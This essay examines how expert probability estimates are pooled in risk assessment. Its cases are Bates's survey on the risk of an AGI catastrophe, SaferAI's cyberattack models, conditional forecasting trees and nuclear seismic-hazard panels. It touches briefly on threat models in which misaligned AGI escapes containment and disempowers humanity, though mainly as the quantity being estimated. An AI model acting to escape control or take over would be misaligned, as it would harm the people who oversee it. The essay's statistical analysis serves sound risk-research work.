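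Bates is a health economist, and his essay answers a question from a grant-maker called the Future Fund: if someone invents AGI, how likely is a catastrophe in which it escapes human control? The fund put the probability at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an answer that would greatly change its plans. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, whose judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest aimed to find new considerations that might change the organisation's views on AI.

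### The survey

Bates found his respondents through a blog and two online forums whose readers are interested in AI risk. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as experts, some only marginally. He adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question, which assumes that AGI is invented, has no 2070 deadline and excludes deliberate misuse. He therefore dropped the first premise, and he added a step about misuse.

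| Step, supposing AGI exists and all earlier steps hold | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 2. Aligned systems (ones that do what people intend) are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| 3. Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| 4. AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
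| 5. AGI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, which don't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed those answers to 1% and 99%. He left answers of 99.9% unchanged, so someone who wrote 100% counted as less certain than someone who wrote 99.9%.

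He also acknowledged that the survey's respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, and that some assumed no other catastrophe would come first while others did not.

### How the synthetic estimates work

Each synthetic estimate combines six answers, one picked at random for each step, with each pick independent of the others. If all 42 people answered every step, there are about 5.5 billion possible combinations. The chance that all six answers come from the same person is only about one in 131 million, so almost certainly none of the 5,000 estimates uses one person's answers throughout.

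Just over half the estimates were below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6% and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that researchers overestimate it because they expect high and low answers to cancel out. They don't cancel out when they are multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

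Suppose half the answers for each of six steps are 20% and the other half are 100%, so the mean for every step is 60%.

| 20% answers drawn | Share of synthetic estimates | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 100% |
| One | 9.4% | 20% |
| Two | 23.4% | 4% |
| Three or more | 65.6% | 0.8% or less |

Raising 60% to the sixth power gives 4.7%, and 89% of the synthetic estimates are below that, so Bates is right that most of them will be low. But their arithmetic mean is also 4.7%, because the few high estimates exactly offset the many low ones.

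This holds for any set of answers. The picks are independent, so the arithmetic mean of many synthetic estimates approaches the product of the steps' arithmetic means, which is premise-based pooling. When a commenter on the essay pointed this out, Bates multiplied the survey's six arithmetic means and got 9.74%, close to the 9.65% from his simulation.

### Counting civilisations

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when we would expect many. The Drake equation gives the expected number by multiplying factors such as how many planets could support life. Published guesses for some factors differ enormously. Sandberg and his co-authors drew one published guess for each factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to see how often the result implied that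 other civilisations exist.

Bates borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The chance of an empty sky is 50%, the average of its chances in the two cases (0% for heads, 100% for tails). Averaging the number of civilisations first gives an expected 5 billion, which makes an empty sky look much more surprising than it is.

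With AI risk, the quantities being averaged are already probabilities of the event we care about, so there is no further calculation that using the average could distort. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 20% or zero, the risk before the toss is 10%. That 10% already accounts for the chance that the risk turns out to be zero.

The 1.6% figure is hard to reconcile with Bates's description of the synthetic estimates as worlds we might live in. If 5% of those worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%.

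One commenter illustrated the point with a bet, since the Future Fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds. You toss a fair coin and a biased one, and you win if both land heads. The biased coin lands heads either 98% or 2% of the time, and you have no idea which, so your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The bet is worth $5 on average, but somebody relying on the 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

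Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, and that he cared much more about the spread of the estimates than about any single average. But the case for that default concerns forecasts that people have made, and nobody gave the synthetic estimates as forecasts. One regular defender of the geometric mean, whom another commenter quoted, recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other, and that exception covers the synthetic estimates if they are possible worlds.

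The spread could still matter to someone deciding what to do. Bates compared it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. If the owner can't find out who did the wiring, the fair insurance premium stays the same. An owner who can find out should do so, and then either replace the wiring or save money on insurance. Bates likewise wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

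A survey of single numbers measures disagreement between people, which may have little to do with how much the risk depends on facts that are already settled but unknown. One respondent might say 50% because the outcome depends on something like a future coin toss. Another might say 50% because the problem is either almost certainly solvable or almost certainly hopeless. The second respondent could learn a great deal from research now and the first could learn nothing, but the simulation treats them identically because they gave the same answer.

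### Keeping each person's answers together

A commenter proposed checking the effect of the mixing by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing those products with the synthetic ones. Bates did this, and the table shows his results next to the figures from pooling each step first.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step pooled, then multiplied | 9.74% | 18.7% |
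| Synthetic estimates pooled | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Respondents' own products pooled | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing answers from different respondents lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.65%, a drop of 44%. People who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to others, and mixing separated those answers. By the covariance identity, the gap of nearly eight points estimates the total effect of covariance across forecasters. Bates put the reduction at roughly half and thought that tolerable when the estimates themselves vary by factors of ten or more.

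The eight points are approximate because some people left questions blank. The simulation draws from whatever answers exist for a step, but a respondent with a blank has no complete product. Multiplying their remaining answers would treat the missing one as 100%, which would make the 17.3% somewhat too high.

The choice of mean matters more than mixing does, whatever the exact size of the covariance. Mixing changes the arithmetic mean by a factor of 1.8 and the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 1.4. Switching from one mean to the other changes the result by a factor of six with mixed answers and more than seven with unmixed ones. At 9.65%, the survey's estimate would have been within the range the Future Fund already considered plausible.

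Mixing has little effect on the geometric mean of odds because most of the products are small, and small probabilities nearly equal their odds. The result is therefore similar to that for a plain geometric mean of the products, which depends only on how often each answer appears. Shuffling answers between people leaves that mean unchanged apart from sampling error. The exceptions are people whose six answers were all high. A product of 80% has odds of 4, and breaking up such sets lowers the pooled odds a little.

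So mixing can't explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, the contrast on which the essay rests, because the unmixed answers fall almost as far, to 2.3%. Most of the fall comes from pooling the answers before multiplying for the first figure and after multiplying for the second, though Bates presented it as the result of taking uncertainty seriously. A very confident answer, such as Bjorn's 99%, sharply raises the pooled value for a step, but whether it is 97% or 99.9% hardly changes that person's own product. Bates agreed in the comments that he had changed his method of calculation partway through the table of averages, and said he had done it because other people's estimates implicitly worked that way.

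Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, about ten times the 2.3% from multiplying each person's answers for the steps and then averaging the products. These figures are comparable because both are geometric means of odds taken over one total per person. Many respondents must therefore have stated a risk well above the product of their own answers. Bates thought they were consistent because the 23.2% was close to the 18.7% from multiplying the averages for the steps. Some of the tenfold gap may come from the data cleaning, which counted an overall answer of 0% as 1%, whereas six low answers can multiply to far less than that. The rest could mean that people overestimate conjunctions, or that they gave the separate steps probabilities that were too low.

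### Does optimism run through all of a person's answers?

A commenter invented Aida and Bjorn to attack the mixing, which treats two people's disagreements about the six steps as unrelated. Bates called this objection the strongest argument against his method. He had already warned in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Bates's example was an AGI made by copying a human brain. Such a system might be easy to align, since it would start out with human values. If the computer picks its first answer from someone who expects brain copies, it should therefore be more likely to pick a low answer for the difficulty of alignment. Someone who answers the conditional questions properly has already accounted for this link, but mixing loses it by pairing that person's first answer with someone else's second. Bates tried drawing from whole distributions instead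 of single answers, and concluded that a better statistician than him could probably fix the problem.

Bates replied to the objection by publishing a table of correlations between the survey's steps. It showed more significant correlations than chance would produce. Most of these were positive, and most involved the step about alignment. Bates took this as some evidence that respondents tended to be optimistic or pessimistic across the steps, but too little to change his conclusion. Another commenter objected that he should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, because the answers are multiplied to get the estimates. The difference between 1% and 10% is small on an ordinary scale but changes a product tenfold.

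Bates also counted the answers below 10%, and the counts look less reassuring than his correlations. Ten people gave 19 such answers: five gave one, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If we scattered 19 low answers at random over 42 people and six steps, we would expect about 0.3 people to have three or more, but three people in the survey did.

Mixing produces so many low estimates because it spreads the very low answers across more of them. Only 24% of respondents gave any answer below 10%, but when the computer draws each answer separately, at least 37% of the synthetic estimates contain one of those 19 answers. A respondent who gives four very low answers produces only one negligible estimate without mixing, but after mixing, each of the four can make a different estimate low.

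One commenter therefore asked Bates to leave out the extreme answers. Removing the lowest and highest tenth of answers at each step raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates accepted that he had overlooked an important limitation, though he doubted that anyone knows enough about these steps to discard the extremes. His doubt is fair, but the headline estimate more than quadrupled when a few people's answers were removed, so it depends heavily on whether those people meant what they wrote. This was an open survey, and some of them may have ignored the conditions or typed a quick guess.

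The commenter who had suggested comparing the products saw that you can't tell from the figures alone which version is better. Mixing may be useful if the links between a person's answers come mostly from errors in reasoning, because it removes those links. But the links are worth keeping if they come from how the steps are really connected.

The first possibility covers people who are gloomy or cheerful by temperament. Mixing can correct for their bias, as pooling the premises can, but it can't correct for a bias that most respondents share. It also adds no evidence, because 5,000 synthetic estimates still contain the opinions of only 42 people.

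The engineer and the economist show the second possibility most clearly. Mixing their answers adds estimates of 1% and 81%, which neither of them would accept. Such a combination may be worth considering, or it may join answers that make sense only within different theories.

An interviewer could get some evidence about which case applies by asking a respondent to suppose their answer to step 2 was wrong, then asking about step 5 again. If the answer to step 5 changes a lot, the two answers belong together. Bates's survey included no such question, so 17.3% and 9.65% both remain defensible readings of the same answers.

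### Merged steps and other data

In one of several checks, Bates made 20 random variations of Carlsmith's values, changing each value by at most 1%, and mixed the results. The total hardly changed, as it should, because mixing matters only when people's answers differ a good deal.

In another check, Bates merged steps that he thought might be inseparable. For example, deploying an AGI may automatically expose it to powerful inputs, and the loss of all human power may itself be a catastrophe. This reduced the six steps to four. Very low estimates became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds barely moved. Bates cited the check as evidence that correlation between steps doesn't undermine his conclusion. Merging steps keeps more of each person's answers together, but the geometric mean of odds hardly responds to that anyway, so its stability is weak support. The arithmetic mean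 would have been a better test.

He also applied the method to the answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and again found many more low estimates than high ones. As in the survey, mixing spreads low answers across more of the estimates. Among the nine reviewers with complete answers, Thorstad's 0.1% and 0.5% affect one product in nine if each person's answers stay together, but 21% of the estimates if different people's answers are mixed.

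To get closer to the Future Fund's question, Bates raised the reviewers' odds by half and assumed that AGI would certainly exist. He admitted that this had no theoretical basis. About 35–40% of the synthetic estimates were then below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis. The share was also about 35–40% when he used only the survey's experts.

### Uncertainty about the steps themselves

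All the synthetic estimates use the same list of steps, and Bates knew that the list could be wrong. He had searched two forums for models of AI catastrophe with a probability for every step and found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews with new probabilities for its steps. His model also assumes a single AGI. If people contain the first one and somebody builds another, they have to contain that one too.

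In a later essay he examined one structural assumption, the order of events. When he let the solution to alignment and the catastrophe arrive at uncertain dates, so that either could come first, the estimated risk fell by about a third. Other changes to a model can raise the estimate. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster, and argues that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the way the layers relate to each other makes disaster more likely than it first appears. Mixing respondents' answers can't uncover errors in a model's structure, no matter how many estimates the computer draws.

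## How working risk assessments combine experts' steps

Bates's simulation usually took each step's estimate from a different respondent. SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyberattack models, could have done the same but kept each expert's answers together.

### One expert at a time

Its most thorough use of human experts is a model of a ransomware attack on a small company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, so the model has ten factors in total.

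The experts estimated the factors at five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test problem the AI could solve. For each of these 50 estimates, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the disagreements, and the experts answered again. The work can take months, so to reduce it the team doesn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

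Each run of the simulation uses only one expert's answers, so the average over many runs approaches the arithmetic mean of the nine experts' own totals. This is conclusion-based pooling. The team chose this method because one person's estimates for different factors may be correlated.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues against splitting attacks too finely, because experts who estimate a narrow step may each imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, and their combined answers may then describe no coherent attack. The same problem also counts against taking each step's estimate from a different person.

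The order of pooling and multiplying can matter even more here than for a chain of probabilities, because the number of attacks and the damage per attack have no upper limit. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks costing $1 million each, and another expects 1,000 attacks costing $10 million each. The average of their totals is about $5 billion, but multiplying their average number of attacks by their average cost per attack gives about $3 billion. If instead one expected more attacks and the other more damage per attack, multiplying the averages could give the higher figure, as it did for the engineer and the economist.

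The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. For the ransomware model, the mean of the simulated totals is higher than at least three-quarters of them. A few very high answers can have this effect, and someone who sees only the mean can't tell which experts gave them.

Murray and colleagues also warn against multiplying best guesses. People tend to report the value they consider most likely, which can differ from the average of all the values they consider possible. An expert might think a step's chance of success is most likely 10% but could be much higher, which makes the average 17%. For three such steps, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.1%, while multiplying the averages gives about 0.5%. The team therefore fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range and draws values from it.

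Keeping an expert's answers together doesn't capture every connection between the factors. More people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but the models leave this out. Suppose an expert considers two cases equally likely: 100 attempts with a 5% chance of success each, or 300 attempts with a 15% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 25, but drawing the number of attempts and the chance of success separately gives an average of 20.

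Human experts estimated only the ransomware model. For the other eight models, SaferAI asked a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The methodology paper at one point describes taking the arithmetic mean of the five simulated experts' estimates. Averaging each factor this way would be premise-based pooling, but the paper's instructions for the simulation are to draw one expert at a time.

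The team compared simulated and human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be under 3% of what it should be. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did, which makes the order of pooling less important, but agreement among five versions of the same language model is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

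### When nobody can answer every question

SaferAI's method needs people who can estimate every factor, and such people may be rare for biological weapons. For that risk, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a panel of biosecurity experts, biological-weapons experts and people who work in biodefence. The panel would estimate how much AI helps an attacker at each stage, and a simulation would multiply across the stages to get an overall chance of success.

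If the simulation uses the panel's combined estimate for each stage, it is pooling premises. This could give specialists' estimates more weight on the stages they know, but the result would not reflect any tendency for the same people to give high estimates at every stage. If each specialist estimates only their own stage, nobody gives a full set of estimates, so such a tendency can't be detected.

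A panel can also estimate each risk directly, without breaking it into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Because there are no steps to multiply, the panel doesn't have to choose between pooling premises and pooling conclusions. But if one expert gives a catastrophe 2% and another gives it 20%, their numbers don't show whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do, who will misuse it or how well defences will work.

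Most current AI risk models treat their factors as independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts and co-written by several SaferAI staff. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But estimating the connections between factors takes a lot of work, since n factors have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means ten pairs for five factors and 45 for ten. The estimates can also be so uncertain that including them brings no benefit, so the paper sees a strong practical case for using fewer factors.

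They also suggest building several models of the same risk with different structures and averaging the results. This is conclusion-based pooling with models in place of people. In weather forecasting, averages that weight each model by its predictive skill have produced well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can set those weights because they soon observe the actual weather, but models of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of predictions checked against outcomes.

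Models that give different totals can still identify the same safeguards as most helpful, and Jackson and colleagues think this agreement may matter more for decisions. It also depends less on the order of pooling. If every expert thinks a defence would halve the chance of one step, the defence halves the group's total whether the group averages the experts' probabilities for each step or their totals. But the two methods can give different reductions if the experts disagree about how well the defence would work.

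### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a method that doesn't break each person's final estimate into steps. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. They then asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would substantially change that estimate.

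The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. Each forecaster's estimates must be consistent with one another. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5% and the probability of a warning event at 20%. If the event would raise their probability of extinction to 13%, its absence must lower it to 3%, because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%.

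The researchers scored each question by its value of information, which depends on how far the answer would move the forecaster's estimate and on how likely each answer is. An event that would move the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

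The highest-scoring question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and then an ineffective response. It had 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question. These scores come from eight people's quick judgments of small probabilities. The method was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend using fewer questions in future.

With a conditional tree, forecasters give the final estimate directly, which avoids the low totals that multiplying many steps can produce. If they exaggerate that estimate, however, the tree will contain the same exaggeration. Asking about each event separately also doesn't show what a forecaster would think if two of them happened, since both might provide the same evidence.

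The order of pooling still matters when a group draws a shared tree. The experts had answered different questions, so McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the whole group's average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average factor by which each event changed people's estimates. This used everyone's answers, but it can produce a pooled estimate higher than any forecaster's own. Suppose an event would raise a worried forecaster's estimate from 30% to 45% and a calm forecaster's from 2% to 10%. Their starting estimates average 16% and their factors, 1.5 and 5, average 3.25, so the shared tree would show 52% after the event. The average of their own estimates after the event is 27.5%.

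McCaslin and colleagues calculated value-of-information scores for each person, then averaged them. They warn that average changes in belief can give a very different picture from those scores.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

Nuclear engineers have had to combine experts' models for much longer. They use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis to estimate how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. One model covers where and how often earthquakes happen, and another covers how strongly they shake the ground. A further calculation accounts for the effect of the soil and rock beneath the site.

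Experts often disagree about these models, so analysts arrange the alternatives in a logic tree. Each branching point represents an uncertain question, and each branch has a possible answer and a weight. An answer can be a single number, such as the size of the largest earthquake a fault can produce, or one expert's whole model. Each path through the tree is a complete calculation, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. If one answer affects how plausible a later one is, the later answer's weight can depend on the earlier answer.

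For example, a tree might have two equally weighted source models. In one, a large earthquake occurs near the site every 1,000 years on average, and in the other, every 10,000 years. The tree also has two equally weighted ground-motion models. Such an earthquake has a 50% chance of shaking the plant harder than its design allows in one model, and a 5% chance in the other. The table shows how many times such shaking would occur in a million years.

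| | 50% chance of excessive shaking | 5% chance of excessive shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Large earthquake every 1,000 years | 500 | 50 |
| Large earthquake every 10,000 years | 50 | 5 |

The mean of the four paths is 151, which equals the product of the average answers to the two questions, just as when mixing answers from different respondents. If one expert had proposed both high models and another both low ones, keeping each expert's models together would leave only the paths with 500 and 5, with a mean of 253. If each had proposed one high model and one low one, the same rule would give a mean of 50.

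Mixing different experts' steps is easier to defend for earthquake risk than for AI risk. One group of specialists often studies where earthquakes start and another studies how shaking travels, and being right about a fault is little evidence of being right about the rock between the fault and the plant. For AI risk, the same person may have estimated all of Carlsmith's premises from a single view of how AI will develop.

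According to the National Academies, an analysis can report its uncertainty as curves for the mean, the median and other points of the distribution. The choice of average caused trouble in the 1980s, when Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by power companies, each used expert panels to assess sites in the eastern United States. Their medians were fairly close, but Livermore's means were much higher at many sites. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts strongly affected those means, and the laboratory also published results without that expert's model. Whether one expert should have that much influence depends on whether they know something the others don't, which can't be determined by any averaging rule.

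### The US guidance on expert panels

In the mid-1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a study of how to use experts in such work. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published its advice in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), which covered earth science but concentrated on how to question experts and combine their judgments.

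The SSHAC process has four levels of increasing complexity. At Level 4, the highest, several experts or small teams each study the data, hear specialists argue for particular models, and build their own complete model of one component, such as the earthquake sources. An integrator, who may be a person or a team, then combines these models, so each expert's view of a component stays whole. At Level 3, a single team hears the evidence and builds one logic tree, settling disagreements point by point as it chooses branches and weights for each uncertain matter. At either level, analysts can afterwards combine any source model with any ground-motion model.

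At either level, the aim is to represent the range of views that the evidence can support, which may differ from the panel's average opinion. Unlike a formula that averages the panel's answers, an integrator can give less weight to two models that rest on the same data, or add a reasonable model that no panel member favours.

In an appendix, the committee also described mathematical methods for combining experts' estimates. A panel of the National Academies found the appendix hard to follow and noted that it didn't cover every method. The panel recommended using the methods as examples instead of fixed procedures, and suggested that combining the estimates by judgment may be at least as valid. Using judgment allows an integrator to respond to the reasons behind an estimate, but a critic who disputes the result has to examine those reasons as well as the arithmetic.

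*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) collected experience from studies at the two highest levels, and Ake, Munson and colleagues later updated the official guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that teams have consistently used the SSHAC process for earthquake sources and ground motion for more than 15 years, but have often calculated the effect of local soil and rock separately. Those separate calculations didn't benefit from the same systematic comparison of alternative models, although the final hazard depends on them too.

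### Checks against outcomes

Decades of practice have not shown which way of combining seismic experts is most accurate, because the events that matter are too rare. The three ways of pairing the models in the example gave 50, 151 and 253 cases of excessive shaking in a million years. If we watched 100 such sites for 30 years, the chance of seeing no cases would be 86%, 64% or 47% respectively, so an uneventful record would barely distinguish between them. A single earthquake can also shake several sites, which makes the record even less informative.

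Cyberattacks happen often enough to offer a better test. The methodology paper points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers should review the model. But Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely in the damage they report, and that investigators often can't tell how much AI contributed to an attack. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to measure what they could have done without it.

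SaferAI ran a small test of its review process. Before sending 12 probabilities and the written reasons for them to a cybersecurity expert, the team changed three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reader can catch bad inputs when the steps are visible, although the test involved one person and covered only the attack without AI.

The first conditional-tree questions resolve in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues propose to check whether forecasters change their estimates of extinction risk as they said they would. This would test how well forecasters predict their own reactions, but not how accurate their estimates are.

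So far, these assessments mainly provide evidence about how much effort each method takes and what a critic can inspect. SaferAI left out some connections between factors to keep its models simple, and it used simulated experts because human panels take so long. The seismic process requires more work, but it records why a team gave each branch its weight. An analyst with the nine ransomware experts' individual answers could leave one person out, or average each factor before multiplying, and report how much the total changed. No record of actual attacks yet shows which of those totals is closest to the truth.
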